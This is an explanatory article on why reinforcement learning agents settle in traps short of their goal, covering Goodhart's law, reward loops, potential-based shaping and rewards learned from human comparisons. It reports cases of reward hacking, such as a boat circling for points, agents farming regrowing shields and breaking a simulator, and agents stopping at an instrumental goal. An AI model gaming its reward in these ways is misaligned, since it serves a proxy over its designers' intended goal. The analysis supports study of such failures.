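# Goodhart's law and trapped agents: why reinforcement learning policies settle short of the specified goal

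## What does it mean for an agent to settle in a trap?

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners that kept circling a lagoon, hitting targets for points, and never finished the race. The program learned by *reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game player or a robot's controller, tries out actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Such an agent sometimes settles in a trap, meaning that it ends up circling, hovering or standing still for good, short of the goal its designers had in mind. Traps that look alike can have different causes and need different remedies.

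### Reward, return and value

At each moment the agent is in some *state*, meaning everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The agent takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, which may be zero or negative. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that has to put away a mug. The robot might get positive reward for bringing the mug nearer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking an action in each state. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* describes the policy as a function that gives each available action a probability. In modern systems, a neural network usually computes this function.

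Training aims at the whole stream of rewards, not at the next one. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, and later rewards usually count for less, by a factor gamma (γ) per step:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its full value; with γ at 0.99, it counts for about 90 per cent. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when an agent runs forever. The *value function* gives the expected return from each state onward. Agents seldom know this function exactly, so they learn an estimate of it, and many act by moving to the neighbouring state with the highest estimate.

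A maze of nine cells shows how these pieces fit together. The agent starts at a fork, where a short corridor leads through cells A and B to the goal in three steps and a longer passage reaches it in six. Only entering the goal brings a reward, which is 1, and doing so ends the run. With γ at 0.9, the short route has a return of 0.9² = 0.81, because two unrewarded steps come before the rewarded one, and the long route has a return of 0.9⁵, about 0.59. For an agent that acts perfectly, the value is 0.81 at the fork, 0.9 at A and 1 at B. These values rise toward the goal, so an agent that always steps to the higher value reaches it. If the learned estimates wrongly peak at another cell, the same rule leads the agent to that cell and keeps it there.

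### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The *true objective* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it into the reward. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in that the agent learns to maximise or uses as a guide. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out that a reward that matches the true objective exactly tends to be sparse (1 for success and 0 for everything else), which makes it hard for agents to learn from. Experts therefore often replace it with a denser reward, which they design by ad hoc trial and error. In other cases, nobody can write the true objective down. For example, a designer who wants a tidy house may reward a robot for reducing visible clutter, but Dharna and colleagues note that the robot could then hide things under the tables.

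Goodhart's law, the usual name for this kind of trouble, comes from central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the quantity of money. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far had the steadiest relationship to incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures chosen as targets. In July 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, lists his *Problems of Monetary Management* as the first to mention the law. In a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a "humorous, throwaway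 line" based on only limited observation. The best-known version is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) illustrates the law with wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, less reliably, births a year or so later. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would be disappointed, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

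In economics the regularity usually breaks because people respond to the new policy. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model a case of this sort: a statistician publishes a formula for scoring people, and the people it will score then alter their own data, at some cost, to get a better result. A maze has nobody in it to respond. The law still applies there, but by another route, and the classification by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, helps to say which. They distinguish four mechanisms:

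- *Regressional*: whoever selects on a noisy measure selects partly for the noise.
- *Extremal*: strong selection leads into unusual circumstances where the measure no longer tracks the goal.
- *Causal*: an intervention on the measure cuts its connection with the goal.
- *Adversarial*: other parties with aims of their own exploit the measure.

People who falsify their data are an adversarial case of Goodhart's law. An agent alone in a maze is usually closer to the extremal case, because its search for reward leads it to states where the proxy and the true objective diverge.

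*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the law a testable form. It defines a *Goodhart effect* as a pattern in which the true objective at first rises as training increases the proxy, then falls with further optimisation. Manheim and Garrabrant apply the term more widely, to any collapse of the relationship between goal and proxy under optimisation. The narrower definition is more useful for trapped agents because it excludes some of them. If the proxy misleads the agent from the start of training, the true objective never rises, so there is no Goodhart effect, however bad the outcome.

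### The closed loop

Training changes the policy. Once training stops, the policy is fixed, and agent and environment form a closed loop in which the state settles the action and the action leads to the next state. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, works this out for small grid worlds without any randomness. Write π(s) for the action that the policy picks in state s, and T(s, a) for the state that follows when the agent takes action a in s. Then a single map,

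f(s) = T(s, π(s)),

sends every state to its successor, and running the agent means applying f over and over.

There are finitely many states, so the agent must eventually return to one it has already visited. The map always sends that state to the same successor, so the agent then repeats the same sequence of states forever. On a grid of 64 cells, the first return happens within 64 steps. Every run therefore ends at the goal, at a single wrong state (where the agent pushes against a wall, for instance), or in a cycle. A *trap* is a state or cycle of states, not containing the goal, that the agent enters under its policy and does not leave. The *basin* of a trap is the set of starting states from which the policy leads into it. The goal also has a basin, and every state lies in exactly one basin.

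The argument needs some care outside grid worlds. An agent with a memory can act differently on its second visit to a place, so the state has to include the contents of its memory. When chance plays a part, a trap is a set of states that the agent never leaves once it enters, and even a small probability of leaving can turn the trap into a long delay. A test with a time limit counts both slow and trapped agents as failures, so Dash distinguishes starting states that eventually lead to the goal from those that lead there within the time limit.

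Learning theorists also use "trap" for a state from which recovery is impossible. An agent can be trapped in the sense used here even when it could escape, because its policy never takes the actions that would get it out.

### Traps and local optima

A stuck agent is often said to have found a local optimum, but this is only sometimes true. In training, a *local optimum* is a policy that no small change improves although a better policy exists. A trap is a place in the environment, and either can occur without the other.

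Suppose the agent in the nine-cell maze has learned the bad habit of turning back to the fork whenever it is in cell A. The outcome depends on what it does at the fork.

If the agent enters the short corridor, it moves back and forth between the fork and A forever, with a return of zero. This is a trap, and its basin consists of those two cells. But the policy is not a local optimum. If the agent continues past A on just one visit in a hundred, it eventually reaches the goal, and its return from the fork rises from 0 to about 0.04. Because such a small change improves the return, training can be expected to get the agent out.

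If the agent takes the winding passage instead, it reaches the goal every time, but its training is stuck on this longer route. The maze itself has no trap, since even an agent placed in A walks back to the fork and goes the long way round. An occasional try at the short corridor wastes two steps because the agent turns back at A, and learning to walk on from A gains nothing while the agent never goes there. Trying the corridor starts to help only once the agent walks on from A in more than about a third of its visits.

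| At the fork | In cell A | What happens | Return from the fork | Does a small change help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | Turn back | Shuttles between fork and A | 0 | Yes |
| Winding passage | Turn back | Goal in six steps | 0.59 | No, though a better policy exists |
| Short corridor | Walk on | Goal in three steps | 0.81 | No, this is the best policy |

A trap can also be a local optimum. Suppose every move carries a small penalty, standing still carries none, and the agent turns back in both cells next to the fork. Standing at the fork is then both a trap and a local optimum, because an occasional step away only adds penalties.

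### Three causes

A trap that training steers the policy toward is worse than one that training cannot easily leave. Suppose the designer of the maze adds a bonus for each entry into A, meaning to mark progress toward the goal. If the bonus is large enough, shuttling between the fork and A earns more than finishing. The trapped policy is then the best one available under the reward, and more training will only perfect it. This is a *specification failure*, because the reward itself favours the trap. DeepMind (2020) gives this explanation for the CoastRunners boat, whose extra reward for hitting blocks along the track made going in circles the optimal policy.

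In a *learning failure*, the reward already favours the goal, but the learner does not find the way there or does not keep to it, so correcting the reward would not help. Examples are the shuttling agent in the original maze, with no bonus, and the agents in Dash's grid worlds. In those grid worlds, only reaching the goal was rewarded, but the trained policies still led from many starting states to wrong cells or cycles.

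A *generalisation failure* is a trap that appears when conditions change and a policy that worked in training no longer works. For example, if an agent has learned to take the winding passage and is then put in a copy of the maze where that passage is bricked up, it may walk into the new wall indefinitely even though the short corridor is open.

One can identify the cause by comparing the trained policy with the best possible policy for the given reward in the training environment. If the best policy would stay in the trap, the reward is misspecified. If the best policy would reach the goal but the trained policy does not, learning failed. If the trained policy reaches the goal in training and gets stuck only under new conditions, it failed to generalise. Anyone can work out the best policy for a nine-cell maze by hand, but in a large environment nobody may know it, and the diagnosis becomes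 a matter of judgement. The causes can also overlap. For example, a bonus at A might be small enough that finishing remains the best policy, yet still attract an agent early in training, which finds the bonus long before the goal. This counts as a learning failure under the test, although the designer contributed to it by adding the bonus.

Three terms from the research literature partly overlap with these causes. *Specification gaming*, or reward hacking, is scoring well on the specified reward in a way that the designer did not intend. *Reward misgeneralisation* occurs when a reward function learned from data fits that data but is inaccurate for the behaviour that the agent later produces. This risk is inherent in the method because, as Karwowski and colleagues observe, optimising a policy against a learned reward shifts its behaviour away from the data on which the reward was accurate.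 For the agent, this is a specification failure, since the reward it receives favours the wrong behaviour. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a policy that behaved as intended in training competently pursues a different goal in new conditions. An agent that goes directly to the wrong place and stays there fits this definition, but the one pushing against the bricked-up passage may not, because it may be lost rather than competently pursuing another goal.

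## When does circling pay more than reaching the goal?

In the nine-cell maze, even a small bonus for entering cell A can make shuttling the best policy. The reward for finishing is 1, but a bonus above 0.19 is enough when γ is 0.9, and a bonus above 0.02 is enough when γ is 0.99. The short calculation that gives these thresholds also explains most of the well-known cases of agents going in circles.

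### What a loop is worth

Suppose an agent can collect a reward r, return to the same state k steps later and collect r again, for ever. Call the value of this loop L, counted from the first collection. After one lap the agent has the same prospects as before, only k steps later, so

L = r + γᵏL, and therefore L = r / (1 − γᵏ).

When k = 1, this is the sum of a constant reward received at every step, a standard example that also appears in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025).

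The agent could instead leave for the goal, which pays G once, d steps after the moment when the loop would first have paid. Leaving is worth γᵈG. Take a loop that pays 1 every 4 steps and a goal that pays 20 after 10 steps:

| Discount factor γ | Value of the loop | Value of the goal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 | Loop |
| 0.95 | 5.4 | 12.0 | Goal |
| 0.99 | 25.4 | 18.1 | Loop |
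| 0.999 | 250.4 | 19.8 | Loop |

An agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 keeps circling, while a less far-sighted agent with a γ of 0.95 goes to the goal. A γ of 0.99 has the same effect as a 1 per cent chance, at every step, that the run ends there, so the agent can expect about 100 steps, or 25 laps. With a γ of 0.95 it can expect about 20 steps, or 5 laps, which are worth less than the reward of 20 for reaching the goal.

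Very short-sighted agents also circle, because they discount the distant goal's reward too heavily. In this example, reaching the goal yields a higher return than circling only when γ is between about 0.775 and 0.985. The upper limit matters more in practice because designers tend to choose values close to 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) describes a "positive circuits" problem at high discount factors in agents trained with rewards from people, who tend to be generous.

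A sensible agent that starts circling never stops to finish, because each lap returns it to the same state, where it faces the same choice. If leaving now is worth V, then one lap followed by leaving is worth r + γᵏV. This is more than V exactly when V is less than r / (1 − γᵏ), the value of circling for ever, so if one more lap is worthwhile, endless laps are too.

Raising the reward for finishing can make the goal worth more than the loop, but no fixed reward is enough for every γ. The loop's value grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while the goal is never worth more than G. In the example, the reward for reaching the goal must exceed 28 at γ = 0.99 and 253 at γ = 0.999.

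The formula for the goal also assumes that the agent will reach it. If the agent succeeds only with probability p, and a failed attempt earns nothing, leaving is worth pγᵈG. At γ = 0.95, where the goal seemed clearly better than circling, an agent that succeeds less than 45 per cent of the time has a higher expected return if it keeps circling.

In the maze, shuttling from the fork collects the bonus b every two steps, so it is worth b / (1 − γ²). Finishing collects b once, on the way through A, and the reward of 1 two steps later, so it is worth b + γ². Shuttling is worth more whenever b is greater than 1 − γ².

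### The boat and the bicycle

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets, not directly by progressing round the course, and the targets reappear after a while. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. Its agent circled in a lagoon, timing each loop to hit three targets just as they reappeared. Although its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, the agent scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

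The comparison with human players does not fully settle whether circling scores more than finishing, because people in a boat race are mostly trying to win and may miss points. However, OpenAI adds that the circling boat scored more than is possible by completing the course in the normal way, so in this case L was greater than γᵈG.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward whenever it headed closer to the goal and lost nothing when it headed farther off. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the goal is far away and the circle has a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets 60 metres closer to the goal and then 60 metres farther away on each lap. Because only the approach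 was rewarded, the agent earned reward for covering the same 60 metres on every lap.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture that quotes the bicycle experiment, reduces the problem to a row of four positions with the goal beyond the last. Each move along the row gives a reward of −1, and moving into the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move to the right along the row. A step right then gives 2 and a step left still gives −1, so moving back and forth between two positions gains 1 per round trip. Without discounting, repeating this eventually beats any fixed reward. With discounting, the result again depends on γ. From the left end of the row, moving back and forth is worth about 51 at γ = 0.99, compared with 103 for going straight to the goal. At γ = 0.999, it is worth about 501, compared with 106.

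Robot football is another example. In course slides from Brown University (2024), a designer wants robots to score goals and adds a reward for getting the ball, but the rewards for touching the ball add up and outweigh the reward for scoring.

### Shields that grow back

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) presents a set of small battles from the computer game StarCraft II, in which each unit of an army acts as a separate agent. The true objective is to win the battle, but the default reward gives points for damage dealt and enemy units killed, plus a bonus for winning. Researchers can instead choose a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a defeat, but in most of the battles agents learn almost nothing from it.

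Agents earn points for damaging an enemy's shields as well as its health. The shields of Protoss units, one of the game's races, regrow, whereas lost health does not come back in the same way. An agent can therefore earn unlimited points by keeping a Protoss unit alive, but only a limited number by killing it. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that his team's policies passed up chances to kill Protoss units and instead repeatedly let their shields recover and damaged them again.

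Samvelyan's account has no figures, but *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has training curves for what looks like the same behaviour. In the battle, three ranged units face five that are stronger at close quarters, so the three win by shooting, retreating and shooting again. With γ at 0.99, the agents soon won almost every time. Later in training, their average return climbed quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. The researchers attribute this to the shields. They inferred it from the reward rule and the curves, though Samvelyan's recollection supports it.

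To keep five strong opponents alive without dying themselves, the agents must already have been good at hit-and-run fighting, so they could find the loop only after they had learned to win. This is a Goodhart effect in the narrow sense of Karwowski and colleagues, because the win rate rose with the proxy and then fell as the proxy rose further. The CoastRunners reports give no evidence of this pattern because they leave out whether the boat ever finished races earlier in training.

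### NetHack, where the score is not really to blame

NetHack usually appears in the same list, but it is a rather different case. A player has to descend more than 50 levels of a dungeon, fetch an amulet and climb back out, which players call ascending. Agents ascend so rarely that a reward for it alone would teach them nothing, so researchers usually reward increases in the game's own score, which depends on kills, gold and depth, among other things. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced this set-up, already questioned whether the score would be enough to train agents to solve the game.

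Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, who organised a NetHack competition in 2021, ranked entries by number of ascensions and then by median score (*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, 2022). No entry came close to ascending, so the score decided the ranking. Several entries stayed on the top levels of the dungeon, where the monsters are less dangerous. This protected weak characters, but it probably also contributed to the large number that starved, because a character that does not explore runs out of food.

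At most some of these entries fit Dharna and colleagues' description of agents that learned to "camp" and kill monsters instead of making progress. The top three places overall went to hand-written bots, which do not learn. The best entry in the neural-network category also kept to the first level, but only its fighting was trained. Hand-written rules controlled the rest, including exploration. Much of the camping was thus a choice by people who wanted a high place in the ranking, and Hambro and colleagues blame the teams, many of which "indulged in strategies that optimised in-game score". In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, this is closer to adversarial Goodhart than to extremal Goodhart.

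The scores are also evidence against the usual reading, that camping earns a higher score than reaching the goal. The average score in a sample of 20,000 successful human games was 6.98 million, while the winning bot's median was 5,300. Camping did score more than dying a few levels down, which was the realistic alternative for these agents. In the formula, G was enormous and p was close to zero. *The NetHack Learning Environment* reports results consistent with this. Its trained agents, rewarded for score and playing as a monk, one of the sturdier characters, got down to level 5.4 on average, and one reached level 11. Entrants in the competition had to play every kind of character, including weak ones such as the tourist and the healer.

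Camping is therefore mostly a learning failure, judged by comparing the trained policy with the best possible one. The score is still a flawed proxy, and some expert players even try to ascend with as low a score as possible. Researchers still use it. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains agents on changes in score, but also reports a separate measure of progress because the score does not always track progress towards winning.

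### Standing still and ending early

The shortest loop is staying in one place. Designers of simulated walking robots often add a survival bonus, a fixed reward b for each time step the robot stays upright. A robot that stands still without ever falling collects this bonus forever, for a discounted total of b / (1 − γ).

Suppose that walking earns 1 more per step than standing but carries a 1 per cent risk, at each step, of a fall that ends the run. With γ at 0.99 and a bonus of 1 for each step the robot stays upright, walking is worth 100.5 and standing 100. With a bonus of 5, standing is worth 500 and walking only about 302, because a fall now loses more future reward and a robot that stands still doesn't risk falling.

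*Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then tested all the policies without a bonus. The policies trained with a bonus of 1 did best by a wide margin. With no bonus, the learning algorithm had too much trouble discovering a basic gait. With a bonus of 5, it exploited the bonus and neglected the other parts of the reward. This last result fits the arithmetic but does not prove that standing around was optimal, because a large, easily collected bonus can also hinder learning when walking would earn more reward.

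A penalty for every step gives the agent a reason to end the run early instead of circling. If each step subtracts 1 from the total reward, the goal adds 20 and there is no discounting, an agent more than 20 steps from the goal gets a negative total by going there. Its best policy is then to end the run with no penalty if it can, for instance by falling into a pit.

Imitation learning, in which agents learn to copy demonstrations, shows how strong this incentive can be. A network called a discriminator scores how closely the agent's behaviour resembles the demonstrations, and a formula converts the score into a reward. Some common formulas give only positive rewards and others only negative ones. In the experiments of *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with positive rewards kept the run going and did not complete the task.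 With negative rewards, agents in the simpler environments completed the task because doing so ended the penalties. They did this even when the researchers fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, which left the reward with no information about the task. In an environment with a quicker way to end the run, the same reward would have favoured that instead.

Published reward functions for self-driving cars have a related flaw. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the higher return to the car that crashed.

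Raising the collision penalty to fix this can trap a learner that still drives badly, because it may correctly find that it does better by not driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* discusses this objection to heavier penalties but doesn't test how often it happens. The objection has some force, because the penalty an agent can tolerate without giving up depends on how well it already drives. A penalty that suits a competent driver can make a beginner stay parked. Still, the penalties in use were far too light for a fully trained driver, since none of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a drunk American teenager.

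### A bonus that no loop can exploit

The bicycle experiment went wrong because the agent could earn the bonus for approaching the goal, undo the approach for free and earn the bonus again. A designer can avoid this by charging for every retreat what the corresponding approach paid. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, which is any function that gives each state a number, for instance a rough estimate of how promising the state is. For each move from a state s to a state s′, the agent then receives, on top of the base reward, the extra reward

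F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In potential-based shaping, the extra reward doesn't change which policies are best, whatever potential function Φ the designer chooses.

The reason is that the extra rewards cancel when one adds them up. Over three steps, with the usual discounting, they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate potentials cancel, so after n steps the shaping rewards add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) tends to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from a given state by the same amount, which preserves their ranking. Nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, which matters because real learners rarely reach the optimum.

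Without discounting, a lap that ends where it began earns no extra reward. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 in Klassen's row of positions, the bicycle still earns 3 for each move to the right, but now loses 3 for each move back. The total reward for a round trip is therefore −2, the same as without a bonus.

With discounting, a lap of k steps from state s earns a shaping reward of −(1 − γᵏ)Φ(s), which is positive if the potential Φ(s) is negative. If Φ(s) = −10 and γ = 0.99, for example, a four-step lap earns about 0.39. Circling forever earns 10 in total, but so does going straight to a goal with potential zero, so the agent gains nothing extra by circling.

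Klassen gives the proof in another form, through *Q-values*. The optimal Q-value, Q*(s, a), is the return that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which E stands for the average over chance and R for the base reward:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and take it away again:

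Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the problem with the extra reward, so that problem's optimal Q-values are the original ones minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, the best action does not change.

When a run ends, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) has not shrunk to zero on its own, so the designer has to give every end state a potential of zero. Otherwise the agent may gain by ending the run short of the goal, in a state with a high potential.

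Ng and colleagues also showed that the condition is necessary in the sense that, for any bonus without this form, there is some environment and base reward for which adding the bonus makes a worse policy optimal. Such a bonus can still be harmless in some environments. The bonus for entering cell A does not have the required form, but finishing is still the best policy as long as the bonus stays below 0.19. However, a designer has to know the maze and the discount factor to be sure the bonus is small enough.

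Potential-based shaping does not correct a wrong base reward. Adding it to the CoastRunners score would leave circling in the lagoon just as rewarding relative to finishing the race, because the theorem shows that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever that policy is.

Potential-based shaping also doesn't guarantee that the agent finds the goal in reasonable time. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without them that starts with the potentials added to its initial Q-values. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at the values, and a bad guess can slow learning. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, but finding it requires solving the original problem. Designers instead use estimates such as the distance to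 the goal, which can mislead an agent when there is a wall in between.

The theorem is old and easy to apply, yet designers often ignore it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* found shaping rewards for driving habits, such as staying near the centre of the lane, in 13 of 19 publications on self-driving. Of the eight it examined closely, none explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping could change the best policy.

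### The environment is part of the specification

Whether a reward can trap an agent depends on whether the agent can collect it repeatedly. Awarding ten points for each target is harmless if targets stay down once hit, because the agent eventually clears them all and has no reason to stay. If the targets come back, the agent may earn more by circling in a lagoon to hit them again than by finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues suspect that the boat would not have circled forever if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the course had had no lagoon. They conclude that designers have to examine the whole environment as well as the reward function.

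An agent can sometimes keep collecting a reward that was meant to be available only once. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Whidden, who trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red*. To encourage exploration, Whidden rewarded the agent for each screen that differed enough from all those it had seen before. The agent soon left its starting room, but then got stuck in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new combinations of pixels. It could collect novelty rewards there more easily than by walking to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

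Closing one loophole may expose another. Dharna and colleagues report that after the StarCraft researchers patched the shield loop, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

These anecdotes don't show how common such loops are. The survey of self-driving research found no blatant ones. It suggests that designers work by trial and error, adjusting the reward when they notice a car driving in circles until it stops. If so, published rewards have already been tuned to prevent loops, and their safety is specific to the roads and traffic used in the tuning. Potential-based shaping does not have this weakness, because its proof doesn't depend on how the environment responds to the agent's actions. The base reward has no such protection, so a designer who moves it to an environment where something respawns has to calculate again whether circling earns more reward than reaching the goal.

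## How can a learned reward hold an agent one step short of the goal?

A designer who can't write down a good reward can ask people to judge the agent's behaviour and have a program learn a reward from their answers. This avoids the hand-written bonuses that sent the boat and the bicycle round in circles. However, people tend to approve of steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself, so the learned reward may include similar bonuses.

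### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The usual method follows Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). While the agent practises, a person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip of each pair. A neural network called the *reward model* gives every step a reward and adds up the rewards in each clip. If clips A and B have totals R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that the person picks A is

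P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

If two clips have equal total predicted reward, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is 50 per cent. The chance rises to 73 per cent if the first clip's total is higher by 1, and to 95 per cent if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the network so that these predictions match the person's answers as closely as possible. The agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the network's output as its reward, and clips of its new behaviour are added to the comparisons. Contractors took three to five seconds for an average comparison, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

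The formula assumes that people judge a clip only by the reward inside it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) argues that people also consider what will probably happen next. Someone who cares only about winning at chess will usually prefer a clip in which the opponent loses the queen, even though nobody wins in either clip. In another example, a robot has to reach a treasure and receives a reward of −1 for every step. One clip shows a single step to the left, and the other shows two steps towards the treasure. The first clip has the higher total reward, so the formula predicts that people will tend to prefer it. Most people would choose the second, unless they believed that the grid wraps round, so that leaving on the left brings the robot out beside the treasure.

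Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a clip by the reward inside it plus the value that the person attaches to its final state:

score = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_T₋₁) + V(s_T).

If people choose by this score but the program fits the simpler formula, the reward it learns will include V. The chess program then gets a reward for taking the queen as well as for winning.

In some cases, V replaces the reward altogether. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, consider pairs of one-move clips that start from the same state. The reward in the starting state is the same for both clips and cancels out, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the two next states. They prove that, with unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the fitted reward equals the value function V plus a constant. With longer clips, the fitted reward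 is a mixture of reward and value.

One remedy is to fit the reward and the value as separate functions. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this recovers a reward that agrees with the person's goals, even if the person is wrong about how the environment works. The proof requires the person's choices between clips to be consistent with their preferences about the long run.

A reward model can also learn to give reward before the goal is reached when no person is involved. In some experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward. On simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 1,400 of these comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this is because the learned reward is positive for "all behaviors that are typically followed by high reward". The program's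 choices did not depend on what would happen after a clip ended, so the reward model presumably learned this from clips that contained both promising behaviour and reward. Early reward helped these agents learn, but it can also give an agent a reason to stop before the goal.

### Three states

Marklund and colleagues describe an environment with three states and two actions, "move" and "stay", in which rewarding the agent early has the worst possible result.

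| State | If the agent stays | If the agent moves | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | Remains there | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise remains | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | Remains there | Reaches the terminal goal | −1 |
| Terminal goal | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state | M |

The *terminal goal* is what the person wants for its own sake, and the *instrumental goal* is a means to it. A policy's score is its average reward per step over unlimited time, which is close to what an agent maximises when its discount factor γ is very near 1.

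Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/50. An agent that always moves spends 50 steps on average in the common state and one step at each goal. A full round takes 52 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or 19/52 (about 0.37) per step, which is the highest rate any policy can achieve.

Suppose a proxy gives a reward of x at the instrumental goal and matches the true reward everywhere else. Under this proxy, going round averages (x + 20)/52 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal averages x. Staying is better under the proxy whenever x is greater than 20/51, or about 0.39. A proxy reward of 1 would be enough to keep the agent permanently one step away from a reward of 20. The agent's true reward would then be −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can get.

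The trap depends on how long the agent has to wait between visits to the terminal goal. With ε at 1/15, a round takes only 17 steps on average, and the proxy reward above which staying is the better choice rises to 1.25, so a proxy reward of 1 does not trap the agent. Discounting also raises this threshold, because the goal's reward is one step away and the long wait comes after it. With ε at 1/50 and γ at 0.99, the threshold is about 0.58.

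A fitted reward may differ from the true one in all three states at once. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy r̂ *conflates* reward and value if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*,

where c is a positive number, k is any constant and β is greater than 0 and at most 1. The constants c and k are there because rescaling a reward or adding the same amount everywhere doesn't change which policies are best. V* is the value function of the best policy, measured relative to that policy's average reward. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the proxy pays the agent for the value of its state and ignores the true reward.

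If V* is set to 0 in the common state, then with M = 20 and ε = 1/50 it is 18.3 at the instrumental goal and 19.6 at the terminal goal. The instrumental goal has the lowest reward of the three states but nearly the highest value, because the terminal goal is only one step away. Even a small share of V* in the proxy reward therefore raises the reward there substantially. If β is above about 0.072, the proxy reward at the instrumental goal rises from −1 to more than 0.39, and the agent stays there.

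The main theorem shows that, however small the minimum degree of conflation, every policy that is optimal under the proxy has a true average reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. An ε below β/3 and an M above 9/β² are sufficient for the proof. For β = 0.1, this means ε below 1/30 and M above 900, although the worked example shows that much smaller prizes can be enough.

For any degree of conflation, however slight, there is an environment in which it is disastrous, according to the theorem. In other environments of this kind, slight conflation can be harmless. When ε is 1/50, for example, a β below 0.02 does no harm however large the prize is. But a reward fitted to comparisons of single moves has a β of 1, and the agent then stays at the instrumental goal whenever M is greater than about 1.02.

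Marklund and colleagues think that two features of an environment make conflation dangerous:

- Some states give a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

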